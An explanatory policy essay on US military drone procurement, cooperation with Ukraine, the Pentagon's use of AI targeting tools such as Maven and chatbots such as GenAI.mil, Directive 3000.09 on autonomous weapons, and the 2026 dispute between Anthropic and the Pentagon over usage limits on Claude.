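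### Whether the drones can reach the fight

Distance is the best argument for continuing to buy advanced ships and aircraft. Bronk's warning about China applies most strongly to small FPVs, whose range of about 10 kilometers is too short even to cross the Taiwan Strait. The US bases on Guam are roughly 2,700 kilometers from Taiwan, so a ship or an aircraft would have to carry the drones most of the way and survive Chinese missiles. American forces would still need ships to move fuel, troops and ammunition.

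CNAS (2024) found that the region's geography puts the United States at a significant disadvantage, because it requires drones with long range and endurance, which "will inevitably cost more" than those used in Ukraine. As a rough guide to the price, an Iranian Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, according to Axios' *U.S. dismissed Ukraine deal for anti-Iran drone tech last year* (2026). If American companies could match that, the Drone Dominance budget would buy between 22,000 and 55,000 such drones instead of 300,000. The Pentagon is developing a long-range drone that looks exactly like a Shahed, according to Jalopnik's *Army Chief Chosen By Pete Hegseth Cancels Experimental Drone Battalion*.

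This weakens the case for sending millions of FPVs to the Pacific, but it doesn't refute Hammes's argument, because his containerized weapons could have a longer range than FPVs. Small drones could also be useful if they were already in Taiwan when a war began. An invading fleet eventually has to come within 10 kilometers of a beach, where Taiwanese crews could attack its landing craft. CNAS concluded that Washington needed a way to supply Taiwan with drones, and called for an affordable mix that the United States could mass-produce.

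Drone Dominance costs about a tenth of one percent of a US defense budget near $1 trillion, so canceling it would barely help the Navy. The $54 billion request, however, is large enough to force the Pentagon to choose between drones and more ships and aircraft.

### Parts, training and safety

Other analysts think the Pentagon should first change how it buys drones. CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* describes how units in Ukraine tell engineers directly what they need, sometimes at hackathons. The units explain a problem at the front and leave the technical design to the companies, which pay for development until they have a working prototype. If the Pentagon places a large order before it has this kind of feedback, it could fill warehouses with drones that an enemy has already learned to jam.

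A shortage of parts could limit production even if Congress provides the money. Chinese companies dominate the world market for small drones and make many of the motors, batteries and other components. US law bars the Pentagon from buying drones with certain Chinese-made parts, so American manufacturers have to find other suppliers, who usually charge more. This probably explains some of the difference between $3,700 and $400. In his memo, Hegseth called for a searchable "Blue List" of approved components and vendors, which would help manufacturers find permitted parts but would not add factories to make them. Any remaining dependence would hurt most in a war with China, when Beijing could cut off supplies just as American forces needed replacements.

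Soldiers also have to carry the drones and learn to use them. Aboulafia (2025), in *July 2025 Letter*, asked what weapon or other equipment an infantry squad would leave behind to make room for a couple of FPVs. He also thought investors seemed more interested in dominance in counter-drone technology by 2027. In Ukraine, experienced pilots have been scarcer than drones, a shortage that buying more drones would not fix.

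The Army created a drone battalion within the 173rd Airborne Brigade, then returned it to airborne infantry less than a year later. Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, gave the order after Hegseth removed Gen. Randy George, who with Driscoll had made drones a priority. Fortune reported that senators who questioned the decision asked for the data behind it and whether the Army or Pentagon leaders had made it. Jalopnik, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, blamed internal politics and perhaps personal grudges. The Army closed the unit while planning to buy a million drones, and less than a year gave it little time to learn how best to use them, though closing a specialist unit can be reasonable if every infantry unit is learning the same skills.

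Speed also carries a physical risk. An Army safety specialist warned in a memo that people rushing to arm cheap drones were ignoring "basic explosive safety principles," The Daily Beast reported, citing CBS News. The specialist wrote the memo after an explosive went off while Special Forces soldiers were disconnecting it from a small drone. One soldier suffered a concussion and cuts to the arm and face. The specialist suspected that static electricity or stray current had set off the explosive. One accident can't show how common the problem is, but a 30-day limit on reviews leaves less time to find a fault like this.

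### Buying from Ukraine

Ukraine could provide drones that have already worked in combat. Axios reported in March 2026 that the United States had dismissed a Ukrainian offer in 2025 of technology to counter Iranian drones. By the time of that report, American forces were using Patriots to shoot those drones down. RBC-Ukraine's *Pentagon officials visited Ukraine last week to push drone deal talk* (2026), summarizing a Politico story, puts the price of a Patriot missile at more than $13 million, an Iranian drone at $20,000 to $30,000 and a Ukrainian interceptor at about $2,500. At that price, about eight interceptors cost as much as a $20,000 drone, and about 800 cost as much as the $2 million missile that Hegseth mentioned.

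Ukraine needs Patriots against Russian ballistic missiles, which small interceptors cannot stop, and the United States needs a cheaper weapon against Shaheds. Kyiv offered to expand production of interceptor drones for the US military but asked for guaranteed deliveries of air defense missiles in return. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said it doubled that total in the first four months of 2026, according to Defense News (2026).

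The proposed agreement includes a five-year contract for Ukrainian drones and joint production of several models, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Some cooperation has gone ahead without it. In March 2026 the Ukrainian manufacturer General Cherry agreed to make drones in the United States with Wilcox Industries, Straight Arrow News reported, and the Pentagon invited Ukrainian companies to take part in Drone Dominance. But Kyiv hesitated to lift its export restrictions while it needed the drones itself. Chinese parts could also cause trouble, since Ukrainian manufacturers have relied on them and the Pentagon would have to insist on replacements.

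Negotiators finished a draft memorandum in May, but Trump still had not signed it in June. Defense News cited a CBS report of a "lack of buy-in" from senior officials at the Pentagon and the White House. In July the two governments signed a statement of intent. Raufoglu's *US, Ukraine Reach Breakthrough Agreement On Drone Cooperation* called it the first formal framework for cooperation on military drones. The statement lets the US military request specific Ukrainian drones for testing and could lead to production in the United States and Pentagon purchases, according to HSToday's *US and Ukraine Sign Drone Testing Agreement*. It does not commit the Pentagon to buying any. On September 22, CBS News' *Ukraine ready to sign landmark drone defense deal with U.S., sources say* reported that Kyiv was ready to sign the larger agreement.

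## How the Pentagon uses AI and how much people control it

Besides drones, the Pentagon's investment in AI includes software that helps choose targets and chatbots that staff can use for office work. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used the AI model Claude to help find and rank targets in the war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026. Claude's maker, Anthropic, was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use the model. A search found no story by Detsch on these systems or the dispute, and the 2024 issues of *Situation Report* by Detsch and Gramer mostly cover subjects such as NATO and the war in Gaza.

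### Maven and GenAI.mil

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to make software pick out objects in drone video, because the military was collecting more footage than its analysts could watch. Google worked on it until employees protested. Kraus (2026) calls it arguably the military's most significant AI project so far in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. The data-analysis company Palantir now supplies the main product, the Maven Smart System.

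The system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one digital map. Image-recognition software marks objects that look like, for example, missile launchers or command posts. An officer can look at the evidence behind a mark and add the object to a list of possible targets. The software helps rank the list and match each target with a weapon. A language model such as Claude can also search written reports and suggest targets from them. An officer still has to approve a strike.

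Manson reports in *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* that every US regional command already uses Maven. In March 2026, she reported on a memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a "program of record," which gives it a stable place in the budget.

An officer's approval is worth less if there is no time to check the target. Suppose that the software proposes 600 targets in a day and 10 officers review them, each working an eight-hour shift:

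10 officers × 480 minutes ÷ 600 targets = 8 minutes per target

At that pace, if 5 percent of the suggestions were wrong, the officers would have to catch 30 mistakes a day. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real, and it gets worse if the officers see only the data the software used. For example, an old photograph of a building won't show that a school has since moved in. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, presents "generals over-trusting their dashboards" as a greater danger than killer drones.

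GenAI.mil, a more ordinary product, gives Pentagon personnel access to commercial chatbots, which they can use to draft memos or summarize documents. In January 2026, Hegseth said that Elon Musk's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network and that he wanted leading models on all of its networks, including classified ones, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). By June, 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil, according to the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI Is Used for Targeting and Planning* (2026). That is about half of the department's roughly three million military and civilian personnel, though a user who asked one question probably counts the same as one who relies on the tool every day.

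Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reported that Hegseth told senators AI would help the military respond faster than any adversary, and that he wanted it "at every potential echelon." Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, found in November that some of the services' early projects had fallen short of the hype. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as his example. The constraints he discusses include testing and oversight, and if the department removes those to go faster, it loses a way to find out whether the software works.

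### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Biden administration issued the current version in January 2023, after a rewrite by an office that Horowitz oversaw. The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

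The word "appropriate" is broad, and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where to send a weapon, how long it may search and what kinds of target it may hit. A weapon searching for warships in an empty stretch of ocean might need little supervision after launch, but the same software would need far more over a city.

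Most new autonomous weapons must pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. Before the military fields the weapon, the same officials must approve it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers look for evidence that the weapon will work as intended against an enemy who is trying to fool it, that operators can understand and control it, and that its use will comply with the laws of war. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

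Some weapons are exempt, including those that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, such as a salvo of missiles, while a person supervises. "Semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt. These normally include drones with terminal guidance.

The directive is therefore a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, and it bans none of them. Because it is a department policy, the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress, though they do not appear to have done so in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026, Tan was still arguing in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions should be updated because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition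 Problem* that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous.

The directive covers weapons, and Maven advises the people who use them, so better definitions would not bring Maven under these reviews. A commander could comply fully with the directive and still approve a list of targets that nobody had properly checked.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first company to put its advanced models on the military's classified networks. Its terms prohibited using them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, a Pentagon memo then gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to all contracts for AI services, which reopened negotiations with Anthropic.

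Matters got worse after US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in early January 2026 in an operation that used Claude. Anthropic later asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a hint that Anthropic might cut off access. Michael said on a podcast that he had wondered "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next operation (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon realized only then how much it depended on one supplier.

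On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of the company's AI model, Claude. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) described two threats. Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic and declare it a "supply chain risk," or he could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make the company adapt Claude. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to have and the second that the military can't do without it.

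Amodei replied a day before the deadline that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026). He argued that current models were not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons forever. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which could combine scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

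Hegseth announced the designation on February 27. He said nobody who did business with the military could do commercial business with Anthropic, Semafor reported. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The formal letters were dated March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. According to Quartz (2026), the Pentagon relied on two laws that Congress wrote to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, and it had never applied the label to an American company. Amodei said the letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement and covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon.

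Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic sued on March 9. The company had to bring cases in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In late March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court and found that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. Neither order was a final ruling, and the second let the Pentagon keep excluding the company from its contracts.

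Claude was harder to replace than to ban. Central Command used it in the war with Iran, which started the day after Hegseth's announcement. In late March, Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) cited unnamed insiders who said rival models might need months to come close. Anthropic's supporters had an obvious reason to spread that view, but the military's continued use of Claude supports it. That use also makes the security argument for the designation hard to believe, since commanders don't normally fight a war with software they think an enemy could sabotage. Michael's worry about depending on one supplier is more convincing.

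By the spring, the Pentagon had agreements with seven other companies, according to the Washington Examiner. Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* on October 26 that it was still unclear whether any of these companies had adequately replaced Anthropic. They cite reports that the military is relying more on OpenAI and struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, although the reports about removing Claude date from March.

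### Who should set the rules

Much of the argument was about who should write the US military's rules, and Michael's position is that a private company should not. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither has much control over a software company's terms of service. A contractor's executives also can't see the intelligence behind an operation. If seven suppliers each set different limits, an officer might have to check which model he was using to know what he was allowed to ask.

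This is a good argument for leaving the decision to the government, but it doesn't show that the government has decided well. "Any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and no US statute bans autonomous weapons. If a company accepts the phrase, the remaining limits on such weapons are the laws of war and a directive whose reviews the deputy secretary can waive. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who must approve a new autonomous weapon.

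Contracts are a poor substitute for legislation. In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini model for "all lawful use" on classified work, on terms reportedly looser than OpenAI's. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) pointed out that without new laws, the companies' red lines could have loopholes. The military can also switch to a supplier with fewer scruples, as it did within hours of dropping Anthropic. Users can download and alter open models, which leaves the makers little power to enforce any limits. The government's review of new models exempts open ones, including many from China, according to a New York Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An unnamed executive complained to the paper that open models could be just as dangerous, though his company may well compete with them.

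Some critics of the Pentagon agree with Michael that vendors shouldn't be in charge. Toh and Mullins trace the problem to decades of privatization, which left the military dependent on a few technology companies. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, blames governance weaknesses that go beyond this one contract. Both views suggest a role for Congress, which could set limits binding the Pentagon and all its suppliers.

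### What the rules should say

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about the rules themselves than their quarrel suggests. The Pentagon told Anthropic that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. The Pentagon's directive requires human judgment over the use of force, and Anthropic objected only to weapons that work without it. But the directive allows fully autonomous weapons that have passed review, and Anthropic would not have let its current models control them. They also disagreed about legal surveillance that Anthropic considered abusive. If the Pentagon had no plans for either use, it would have lost little by accepting the limits. It refused because it did not want a supplier to have a veto, and perhaps because it wanted to keep both uses available.

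Critics mainly complain that the Pentagon's policies and testing have fallen behind its purchases. One senator said the department's AI policies "lag behind" its spending plans, according to Marine Corps Times. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, argues that the public lacks even basic information about which systems the Pentagon is adopting and how safe they are.

The staffing figures support them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled only three of its 10 posts. In May 2025 Hegseth also ordered cuts to the office that oversees weapons testing, from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025):

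(94 − 45) ÷ 94 ≈ 52 percent

Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant work. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, because the military services do most of the testing themselves. But a service that wants a weapon has a reason to rate it favorably, and second opinions help correct for that. That October, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that the Pentagon had refused to justify the cuts, and said that programs worth $74.5 billion could escape oversight (Senator Warren's office, *Sen. Warren, Rep. Norcross Press Pentagon on Refusal to Provide Justification*, 2025). The cuts leave fewer people outside the programs who could notice if an AI system were unsafe, though they don't prove that any particular system is.

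Congress has been slow to act. A Senate bill would increase oversight of the commercial models the Pentagon uses, and by June lawmakers also wanted controls on AI in targeting and planning. Such rules could apply to Maven, which the weapons directive doesn't cover. To make a difference, they would have to address both how officers check a target and whether someone approves it.

International rules are further off. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, the United States, China, Russia and Israel declined to sign a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Horowitz warned at the time that United Nations efforts to write binding rules risked no longer reflecting what armies were doing.

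In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after their talks. Even a written agreement might change little, because "involved" could mean that a human is in the loop or only on the loop.
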